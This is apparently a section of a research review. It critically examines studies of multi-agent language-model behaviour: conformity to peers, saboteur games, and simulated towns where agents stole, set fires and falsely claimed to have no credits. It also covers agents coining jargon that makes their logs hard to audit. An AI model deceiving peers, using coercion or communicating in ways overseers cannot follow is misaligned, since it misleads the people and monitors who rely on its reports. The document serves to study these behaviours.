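Tekofsky doesn't report success rates, detection rates or the number of attempts. If all twelve agents rolled on each of the nine days, the expected number of saboteur turns is 108 ÷ 6 = 18, or 1.5 per agent. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 never rolled a 1, and Tekofsky acknowledges that the agents had unequal chances. These are too few turns to rank the agents by how well they deceive, since an agent that succeeds half the time will still fail twice in a row in a quarter of cases.

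She concludes that practice helped, because both successes came on an agent's second try. But Sonnet 4.5 seems to have refused its first chance, so it may have learned mainly from watching others. She also thinks the refusals were contagious. Sonnet 4.6 refused because a vote against it would have stopped it from working on the game, and Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. But the two models are closely related and could have reached the same decision independently.

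In the most striking case of agents believing a false claim, which did not involve a saboteur, DeepSeek-V3.2 said it had found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. This happened on the second day, after technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 was apologetic even though it was innocent.

The other agents couldn't search o3's computer when it invented its contact list, but here they could have examined the script themselves. GPT-5 had a one in six chance of being a saboteur before any evidence, and odd spacing should hardly have raised it. However, a vote doesn't show what an agent believes. Voting out an innocent agent deprived the group of its help for one day, while a missed saboteur could win, so an agent with serious doubts might still have voted against GPT-5.

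### Abandonment and repair

Questions with a single right answer make belief easier to measure. The researcher records an agent's answer before and after it hears from the others. The abandonment rate is the share of its initially correct answers that the agent gives up, and the repair rate is the share of its initially wrong answers that it corrects.

Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own. After a discussion it drops 12 of those and repairs 8 of the other 30. Its abandonment rate is 12 ÷ 70, or 17 per cent, and its repair rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27 per cent. It repairs at a higher rate than it abandons, yet it ends with 66 correct answers, four fewer than before, because it had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. In general:

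final accuracy = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r

where a is the initial accuracy, d the abandonment rate and r the repair rate. Discussion helps only if r ÷ d is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). An agent that starts at 70 per cent must repair at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it abandons, and one that starts at 90 per cent at more than nine times. A strong agent can therefore lose accuracy in a discussion even if it is quite good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

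### Debates between strong and weak models

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested live discussion in groups of three agents, which ran on various combinations of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasons in two further rounds and could revise its own. A majority vote then decided the group's answer. The questions came from tests of common sense, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics, with 100 questions per test and five repetitions.

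Ten groups each took three tests, voting before and after a debate. Accuracy fell after the debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. On the common-sense questions, it fell for all ten groups.

Scores on MMLU fell even in a group that didn't mix models, with three copies of Mistral dropping from 33.6 to 24.4 per cent. A group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent, but a group with one agent from each of the three models rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent. Because each developer supplied only one model and the models differ greatly in ability, the design can't separate the effect of mixing developers from that of mixing strong and weak agents.

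In some groups, voting lowered scores more than debate did. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6 per cent on MMLU when working alone. When it voted with two Mistral agents, without discussion, the group scored 65.8 per cent, and debate lowered that to 58.8. About 17 of the 24 points were lost because the Mistral agents outvoted the better agent, and seven because of the exchange of arguments.

Wynn and colleagues also found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. As in the example above, this doesn't necessarily mean that agents were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Neither rate can be calculated, because the results appear in charts without exact shares. Agents abandoned a right answer most often when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would score a point for each correct answer did not reduce these changes, and in many cases there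 were more of them.

### How far agents follow a majority

In a live debate, how often an agent abandons its answer depends on both how often the other agents contradict it and how readily it gives in. Researchers can measure how readily it gives in separately by writing the other agents' answers themselves.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, read the answers of six invented peers and answered again. The models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers when all six were right.

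Individual models differed widely from these averages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its correct answers and repaired 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones, so it adopted almost any answer its peers agreed on. Google's Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4 per cent and repaired only 5.0 per cent. A test that used only wrong peers would make Gemma look like the better judge, although it mostly ignored its peers whether they were right or wrong.

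Qu and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a baseline in which the peers disagreed, wrong peers raised the rate at which agents abandoned right answers by 47 points, while right peers raised the rate at which agents corrected wrong ones by only 19. But in that baseline, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most support, which would have made agents less likely to abandon right answers and more likely to correct wrong ones in the baseline. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are harder. The direction of their finding may hold, but the size of the gap depends partly on the baseline.

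In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 larger open-weight models, which anyone can download. They varied what the models' peers said about questions from MMLU, GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models dropped for their peers' wrong answer.

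| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one gave the right one | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All four, expressing certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| All four, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Whether a model gave in depended on the number of peers and on whether it could check the answer itself. A model can work out many MMLU answers, but a SimpleQA question gives it no way to confirm a half-remembered date. Across the 23 models, those more accurate on MMLU gave in less (a correlation of −0.64), and model size made no difference. Some of the abandoned answers were only lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had also kept against one wrong peer, the MMLU figure fell from 22.8 to 14.7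 per cent.

### Confidence, rank and expertise

The table also shows that peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty. This happened on all three tests, and at least 21 of the 23 models responded this way. Giving a short reason made peers slightly more persuasive. If the same holds in the Village, Gemini's technical-sounding names for its bugs may have persuaded other agents more than its insistence did.

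When Qu and colleagues gave one of the disagreeing peers a label such as "team leader", abandonment rose modestly, from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent. When they raised the number of labelled peers from one to five, models moved about 30 points towards those peers' answer, whether it was right or wrong. However, the labelled peers all supported the same answer and the rest supported the opposite one, so five labels also meant a majority of five to one, which may explain most of the shift.

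In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one agent knows more than the others. Teams of four ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, an exercise that NASA experts have also completed. One agent in each team received the experts' information, and the team then discussed the problem for four rounds. Each team had four copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each.

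On average, the teams' rankings had 79 per cent more error than the expert agent's own. Telling the teams who the expert was made no clear difference (82 per cent). In a similar exercise about a shipwreck, the figures were 56 per cent when teams were not told and 59 per cent when they were. The pattern appeared in both single-model and mixed teams, which suggests that differences between developers did not cause it.

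The transcripts show agents compromising with one another. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, since the crew would land on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to spoil the result, the team's score barely suffered.

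Pappu and colleagues also ran teams on standard benchmarks with stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The percentages of correct answers look different:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
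| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Teams that were not told which member was the expert scored 28.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, 41.1 per cent below the 47.5 they would have scored by picking the right member every time. Pappu and colleagues wrongly describe this as the largest loss when the team knows who the expert is. With the expert named, the shortfall was 24 per cent, and the team beat its best single member on four of the five tests. The researchers picked the expert for each question by checking which agent had answered correctly, information a real team would not have.

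These agents deferred to a named expert at least some of the time. Compromise may have done more harm in the Moon ranking task because a ranking offers a middle position on every item, which a multiple-choice question does not. The stronger models may also be better at deferring.

### Whether the developer's name matters

Village agents know which developer made each of the others because each agent is named after its model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the effect of such labels on 12 open-weight models. Seven scripted peers gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, models switched to it 13.3 per cent of the time. They switched 16.4 per cent of the time when the prompt described the peers as members of the model's own family, a difference that could be due to chance. They switched only 6.9 per cent of the time when the prompt described the peers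 as GPT models, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

This reaction doesn't depend on an opinion about GPT, since assigning a model to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green" lowered the rate further, to 4.2 per cent. The other family was always GPT, so the experiment doesn't show how a Claude agent treats a Gemini agent. The peers were also always wrong, and a model that discounts outsiders when they are wrong may do the same when they are right, as Gemma did with everyone.

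Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when a member of the other group correctly contradicted it. Averaged over the different kinds of label, the rate rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. A correct dissenter from their own group made almost no difference. Hussain and Nielbo, who used no group labels, found that a correct dissenter helped. If the labels explain the difference, a warning from another developer's agent could backfire in a mixed group.

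These figures all come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason step by step, the rate without labels halved to 6.7 per cent and most of the effects of group membership disappeared. Village agents write down thoughts before they act, so a developer's name probably influences them less than the main results suggest.

### Instructions to stand firm

Reasoning doesn't always make an agent more selective about which answers it accepts. In Qu and colleagues' test, models abandoned their answers 63.9 per cent of the time without reasoning and 36.5 per cent with it when their peers were unanimously wrong, but reasoning also made them accept fewer correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five kinds of instruction. With the strongest, which asked the model to reflect, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers on MMLU fell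 by 7.9 points, and the rate at which they corrected wrong ones fell by 15.3.

The one exception was on MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. On these, having the model reason first lowered abandonment by 7.2 points and raised repair by 9.6. It changed neither by much on subjects that rely on recall. An instruction can make an agent more stubborn, but the agent needs some evidence of its own to tell a right peer from a wrong one.

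### What short tests leave out

Village agents can often get that evidence with their tools. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools to help where reasoning can't, though they have not tested this. Village agents should therefore do better than the tested models on claims they can check. Claims about another agent's inbox, which they can't check, are closer to the SimpleQA questions, on which models gave up most of their correct answers.

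Memory could make errors last longer. When an agent abandons its answer in a test, this affects one question, but a Village agent may carry the new answer in its memory. It may also hear the same false claim many times. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of accepting the claim each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it accepts the claim at least once in ten hearings is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The occasions are unlikely to be independent, and Wynn and colleagues' agents resisted less in the second round than in the first.

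The tests may also overstate how easily agents accept a correction. On SimpleQA, models that had answered wrongly switched to their peers' correct answer 94 per cent of the time. But the agents looking for o3's contact list rejected correct information from viewers for days. They had their own notes and three other agents supporting the false belief, while a model in a test has only the answer it gave a moment earlier.

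The peers in these tests also have no history, so an agent can't learn over several weeks that one colleague invents things and another checks its work. Nor can it choose whose messages to read. Most of the models were small, and none of the studies used the newest systems in the Village.

AI Digest could measure both rates under more realistic conditions in a side Village. It could give agents a set of facts to record, half of them wrong, and have another agent contradict each one during ordinary work. It could then ask about the facts a day later and a month later to learn how many true ones the agents had abandoned, how many false ones they had corrected, and whether those changes had lasted.

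## Emergence World: four single-model towns and one mixed town

In Emergence World, agents affected one another for fifteen days, compared with minutes for each exchange in short tests of belief. Akkil and colleagues ran its five towns of ten agents each in March and April 2026. One town ran entirely on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and one on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

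Some models broke the town's rules more often in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, and others broke them less often. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on which other agents it lives with. That is plausible, but roles, early deaths and chance could also explain most of the differences they report.

### How an agent stays alive

Each town has more than 40 places and offers more than 120 tools, many of which work only in a specific place. Agents vote at the town hall, for example, and do research at the library. Every agent has four needs, scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Energy falls constantly, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero.

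Recharging energy costs credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three. To earn more, it has to present its recent achievements at a regular meeting, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask another agent for credits or steal them.

Any agent can put a proposal to a vote, and it passes if 70 per cent of the agents support it. In a town of ten, the proposer therefore needs six others. Successful proposals change the simulation by amending the constitution, moving resources, adding tools, or creating or removing agents. Akkil and colleagues report in the company's announcement of the study that an agent called Mira once cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

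Three tools count as crimes when an agent uses them successfully. An agent can punch another agent, steal up to ten of its credits, or set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. The designers included these tools to create moral dilemmas, and the instructions partly encourage and partly discourage their use. The system prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, but adds that physical violence is criminal. It describes theft as illegal and "not recommended". The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

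A model that treats the town as a role-playing game could interpret that last phrase as permission. The crime count therefore partly measures how a model handles contradictory instructions in a fictional setting. Nobody has shown how well the count predicts what the same model would do with a company's real money.

### What happened in the five towns

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Confirmed deceptions |
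|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | More than in any other town, close to 55% in favour | 12 |

Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes for the mixed town in their announcement but 237 violations in their paper, and they don't explain the difference. The figures for individual agents add up to 237.

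Fortune (2026) reported the results as a comparison of models, with Claude's town the most stable and Gemini's the most criminal. But a town's crime total depends on how long its agents lived, and Gemini's was higher than Grok's largely because its agents survived longer. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes in fifteen days and Grok's committed 183 in about four, which is about 46 a day in both towns. If Grok's last agents survived into a sixth day, as the paper's daily counts suggest, Grok's rate was nearer 30.

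The agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed only two crimes, but this is weak evidence of the model's restraint because they took few actions of any kind. The two crimes made up 0.4 per cent of their actions, so the ten agents together took only about 500. The agents neglected the steps they needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

On the first day, Claude's agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution, compared with 15 in the mixed town and 12 in Gemini's. They voted for nearly every proposal, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping.

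The gap between no crimes in Claude's town and 683 in Gemini's is unlikely to be luck. Both towns had the same ten roles and the same rules, and Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs gave the same overall picture. The choice of model therefore probably makes a large difference in this environment. However, the prompts also differed slightly between towns, because each agent's prompt names the model that powers it. An agent might therefore act partly on what it has read about Grok or Claude.

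### Who broke the rules in the mixed town

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, or 91 per cent.

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
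| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Genome | Scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

Akkil and colleagues say these counts cover punches, thefts and arson, but they describe Kade's three violations as two thefts and a threat, so the counts seem to include threats as well. They also give two figures for the fires Flora set, 28 in the breakdown by agent and 56 in a narrative of the run.

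The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three violations. Its violation rate was 0.6 per cent, so it took about 500 actions, compared with roughly 1,500 for Flora and 3,300 for Mira. It may have died early, but Akkil and colleagues don't report when each agent died. Per action, Anchor broke the rules a fifth as often as Mira and less than a tenth as often as Flora.

### The claim of "normative drift"

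To see whether company mattered, Akkil and colleagues compared each model's violations, as a percentage of its actions, in the two settings:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

They call the pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it and is not a fixed property of its model. They put it more strongly in the announcement, writing that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town and that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

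It is not clear which norms the agents were supposed to be drifting towards, because Akkil and colleagues describe the same ten agents in conflicting ways. They attribute Grok's better behaviour to a majority that rarely broke the rules, but elsewhere they praise the two Claude agents for carrying on with their research among a majority that often did. The first description is accurate, since two of the ten committed nine tenths of the violations. Claude's agents therefore can't have picked up theft by copying the majority.

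### Claude's three violations

Claude's rise from 0 to 0.04 per cent comes from three acts that one Claude agent, Kade, committed against another agent, Flora, on a single day. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole credits from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

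One such episode could easily have fallen in the mixed town by chance. Kade took 1,826 actions in Claude's own town. Suppose that the other nine agents there were about as active, for a total of 18,260. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168. If an episode like this was equally likely to follow any action by a Claude agent in either town, the chance that it would happen in the mixed one is:

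8,168 ÷ (8,168 + 18,260) = 31 per cent

What Kade wrote is better evidence than the rates. Its threat leaves little doubt that the fires provoked Kade, so Flora's presence did affect what a Claude agent did. But provocation can change an agent's behaviour without changing its norms. An agent that was always willing to steal from whoever burns its home will look peaceful in a town where nobody burns anything. If Kade had learned to steal from its neighbours, it should have gone on to rob agents that had done it no harm, and it didn't.

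The difference affects how a developer would look for the problem. A short test with one Claude agent and one scripted arsonist should reveal a willingness to retaliate. Detecting norms that shift over weeks of contact would take a long run, and Kade's case shows no sign of such a shift.

### Grok's roles and early death

Grok's rate fell much further than any other model's, from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent. With 2,277 actions in the mixed town, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the distribution of roles is a more likely explanation.

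In Grok's own town, fighting began within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Of these three agents, only Blackbox ran on Grok in the mixed town, while Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents there.

The role texts help explain why these three might fight. Anchor is told to "manufacture productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary. Flora is told to use its resources to build loyalty "or destabilize rivals", and Blackbox to "take what you can". Grok's other two agents in the mixed town had milder instructions, Genome to design experiments and Anvil to improve the town's tools. Grok's average covers all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed town, where another model played two of the most combative roles.

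An agent's role text doesn't by itself determine how it behaves. Anchor, running on Gemini, had the most combative instructions in the town but hardly ever broke the rules. Mira's role text is about trust tests and social experiments and doesn't mention physical force, yet Mira committed 102 violations. Akkil and colleagues never ran the mixed town with the models in different roles, so they can't tell whether Flora's behavior came from Gemini, its role or the combination of the two.

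Akkil and colleagues could remove part of the problem with their existing data by comparing each agent in the mixed town with the agent of the same name in that model's own town. Blackbox on Grok, for instance, appears in both. The paper includes one comparison that keeps the role the same. Kade broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude and in 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed town and the Grok figure from the Grok-only town, so the other agents around Kade changed along with the model. Outsiders could also compare the matching agents if they had the logs. Akkil and colleagues write that they are releasing the logs, but a June copy of their project's GitHub page still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon".

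The two Grok figures also come from different circumstances. In Grok's own town, all the agents died within about four days, and an agent running out of energy has more reason to steal credits. Comparing only the first four days of each town would be fairer, though the agents in Grok's town might still have been more desperate.

An agent's neighbours could also have affected its behaviour in a simpler way, without the agent adopting their norms. If all ten agents are inclined to hit back, one punch can start a long chain of retaliation, which is more likely to stop if only three of them are. This would support Akkil and colleagues' broader argument that tests of one model can mislead, because the same agent would do more harm in one group than in another.

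Gemini's smaller fall, from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, may not reflect a change in behaviour. The 4.2 per cent figure is an average over the actions of three very different agents, and Mira took more than twice as many actions as Flora. If Flora had been as active as Mira and broken the rules at the same rate, the average would have been 5.1 per cent.

Akkil and colleagues also base their claim on the mixed town's crime curve, which rose steeply and then levelled off, unlike the curve of any single-model town. They suggest that the agents either ran out of reasons to offend or began to restrain one another. But according to their announcement, the curve levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which suggests a simpler explanation.

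### Deception in the town without crime

A count of punches, thefts and fires misses anything an agent does by talking. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns. It flagged 81 as deceptive. They then checked each flag against the record of credit transfers, the votes and the action logs:

| Result of the check | Flags |
|---|---|
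| Confirmed deception | 39 |
| Declared experiment | 11 |
| Not deception | 14 |
| Impossible to check | 17 |

Fewer than half of the classifier's deception flags were correct. It sometimes marked truthful reports of a theft or fire as fabrications, so an agent that exposed another's crime could look dishonest. It also counted offers to buy votes as lies. A study that relied on the classifier alone would have reported roughly twice as much deception as actually occurred.

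Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In nearly all of the 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the records showed that it still had credits. The check can't establish intent, but an honest mistake seems less likely here than with o3's contact list, because each agent sees its balance in the prompt at the start of every turn.

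The 11 declared experiments also came from Claude's town. Its agents had passed laws that rewarded testable research, and some responded by planting false claims to see whether the others would notice. Akkil and colleagues left the experiments out of the total because whether a sanctioned experiment counts as a violation depends on the definition.

Emergence World concludes that a town free of crime can still be "the worst at honesty". That ranking is weak, for several reasons, some of which it reports. An agent that makes the same false plea to five others gets five flags, and all 29 flags in Claude's town come from about six episodes. Claude's town also had ten living agents for the whole run, while Grok's four confirmed cases came from about four days, which is nearly the same number per day as in Claude's town. The check works best on lies about money, because the system records every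 transfer. In Gemini's town, half of the 16 flags concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute.

The timing is more informative, because the classifier flagged nothing in Claude's town until the tenth day, and a one-week run would have missed the deception. This is a good argument for long runs, but it is in tension with another of Akkil and colleagues' conclusions, that a town's character is essentially fixed within the first week.

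In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from the two Claude agents. The classifier had flagged the Claude agents four times, but in each case they were genuinely offering credits for votes. Akkil and colleagues attribute ten of the 12 deceptions to Gemini agents, but they also say that three flags against Grok agents were confirmed, which would make 13. They take this pattern as a sign that dishonesty, like crime, depends on the model an agent runs on.

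The single-model towns don't fit that reading, since Claude's had 18 confirmed deceptions and Gemini's had five. It isn't safe to infer from Kade's three violations that bad company corrupts Claude, because the same reasoning would take the fall from 18 deceptions to none as evidence that bad company makes Claude more honest, which isn't a safe inference either. The ten agents in Claude's town had only about six episodes of deception among them, so any two of those agents might well have taken no part in any.

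Even a confirmed false statement may not be a lie. Akkil and colleagues list a claim about an agent called Lux among the mixed town's false statements. Lux did not exist, but the survivors had voted to create it, and the town hall's official record marked the proposal as implemented. Kade and Lovely also published a letter welcoming Lux. An agent that spoke of Lux as real may have believed the record.

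The agents also may not have known that lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues say that every agent received an explicit ban on deception, but the prompts and constitution they reproduce contain no such ban. The researchers also define this category of misconduct as acts that break no explicit rule.

Agents offered corrupt deals far more often than they carried them out, so judging them by their messages alone would make them seem much more corrupt than they were in practice. In Grok's town alone, agents offered to trade something for a vote about 25 times and offered a bribe five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In one of those two trades, an agent in the mixed town received credits for its vote, then returned them and publicly rejected the deal.

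### The study's limits and its sequel

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's limits. They ran each town several times but published only one run of each, and they don't say how many runs there were. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they describe their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. All four models were cheaper, faster versions, chosen because running ten agents for fifteen days is expensive, so the results may not hold for the developers' best systems. They also accept that counts of votes and forbidden acts are imperfect measures of governance and crime.

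They are less cautious when defining the crime measure, where they say that a high count under identical rules shows that a tendency to coercion is "attributable to the model". Press coverage went further. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributes to the researchers the view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't seem to fit Grok's agents, which were punching each other within hours.

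In September 2026 the company released results from a second study, Emergence World 2. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, it ran for 16 days with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The study had seven single-model towns and one mixed town. Grok's town again died out on the fourth day.

A second early collapse, with a newer version of Grok, makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but it doesn't show that Grok agents are unusually violent or careless in general. The same company built both towns with a similar set-up, so Grok may be handling one feature of that set-up badly, such as the rules for recharging energy. Another team could test this by giving Grok agents free energy and seeing whether they still fight.

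Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the company added shocks to the sequel, such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to remove another agent, much as the Village agents had voted out GPT-5.

In the second study, the agents also coined so many expressions that the researchers could not understand a large share of the messages. La Nación puts the share at up to 55 per cent in Gemini's town, about 50 per cent in GPT's and more than 40 per cent in Claude's, but mostly under 5 per cent in the towns that ran on models from Alibaba and Mistral. Some of the phrases had a clear use once the researchers worked them out. In the mixed town, agents used the phrase "cold read", meaning an independent check to settle a dispute,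 1,472 times. Obscure wording is therefore not in itself a sign that agents are hiding something, but it would make long runs much harder to audit with checks like the one on the 81 flags.

No independent team seems to have repeated either study yet. The evidence that mixing changed the agents' behaviour comes from one published run of one mixed town, in which each agent kept the same role and model throughout.

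## A simulated social network that rotates models across roles

Emergence World's fixed roles made it hard to tell the effects of the model from those of the role. Repeating a run with the models assigned to different roles can separate the two. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) rotated models in 214 short simulations of a social network. They found that the model behind an agent affected how many comments its posts received, whichever character the agent played. The size of this effect depended on which other models were present and on the rules of the network.

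### How the network works

Each simulation used two, three or four models, with ten agents per model. The models came from a pool of five: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Mistral AI's Magistral-Small and Z.ai's GLM-4-32B. All five are open-weight and have 20 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The roles were personas from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the site has more than two million registered agents. Each simulated agent's prompt contained the name, biography and up to five earlier posts of a real Moltbook agent. One persona, Clawd_Clawd1984, specialised in security audits and code optimisation.

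Each simulation lasted 100 steps, and about 30 per cent of the agents took a turn at each step. On its turn, an agent saw a summary of its own recent activity and a feed of 20 posts. It could open a post to read the discussion below it before writing one post or one comment. The feed favoured recent posts with many comments, but random noise gave each agent a different selection. The feed didn't show comment counts.

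Every agent published one post before the first step, so that no model gained an advantage by posting first. When a model's agents had written more than their fair share of posts by over five percentage points, the software allowed them only to comment until the share fell. Unlike in the Village, the prompts never named the model behind an agent, so a model's reputation could not influence who answered whom.

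### What rotation separates

Suppose that model X plays the personas in set A, model Y plays those in set B, and X's posts draw more comments. The reason could be the model or the personas. A second run with the models swapped can tell these apart, as in this invented example, which gives comments per post:

| | Personas A | Personas B | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | X: 14 | Y: 8 | +6 |
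| Second run | Y: 12 | X: 10 | −2 |

The first run makes X look far better than it is, and the second makes it look worse. X's average lead of 2 comments is the effect of the model, because each model has played both sets of personas. The personas in set A draw four more comments than those in set B on either model. If X had led by 6 with one set and by 0 with the other, that would have shown that its advantage depended on the role.

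Roytburg and Ippolito ran all ten possible pairs of models and all ten possible groups of three. They used both assignments of personas for each pair and three of the six possible assignments for each group of three, so that every model played every set of personas. They did this with five random draws of personas for the pairs and three for the groups of three, which made 100 runs with two models and 90 with three. The other 24 runs used every model except Gemma and only two draws of personas.

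Researchers can also match roles without rotating models. *Physics of Agents* (2026) describes a group of 64 agents in which each of 32 personas appeared twice, once on GPT-5.6 Sol and once on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This matches the roles within a single run, but it also puts two copies of every persona into the same conversation, which could change what the agents do.

### Measuring excess attention

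To measure who responds to whom, Roytburg and Ippolito compare the comments that one model's agents leave on another's posts with the number expected if agents chose whom to answer at random:

H = observed share ÷ expected share − 1

The shares are fractions of all comments in the run, leaving out comments by agents on their own posts. In a network of 30 agents with ten per model, a random comment has a 10/30 chance of coming from an agent on model X. The author of the post is one of the other 29 agents, of which ten run on model Y. The expected share of comments from X to Y is therefore:

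(10 ÷ 30) × (10 ÷ 29) = 0.115

If 16 per cent of all comments go from X to Y, H is 0.16 ÷ 0.115 − 1, or about +0.39, which means X's agents comment on Y's posts 39 per cent more than chance predicts. An H of 0 means no preference, and a negative H means avoidance. For comments between agents on the same model, only nine possible authors remain, so the expected share is 0.103 and the same 16 per cent gives an H of about +0.55.

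The expected share assumes that all agents comment equally often. If X's agents wrote 50% more comments than the average agent and spread them evenly, X would have an H of +0.5 towards every model without preferring any of them. The average of the H values that a model receives from all the others largely avoids this problem and is a better guide to its popularity than the H value for any single pair.

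### Which models drew comments

The clearest result is that agents running gpt-oss-20b drew more than their fair share of comments. In the 94 runs that combined it with one or two other models, they received on average 1.42 times that share, and they were the most commented-on group in 94 per cent of those runs. Agents on all five models, including gpt-oss-20b itself, commented on posts by gpt-oss-20b agents more than chance predicts, with average H values between +0.27 and +0.55.

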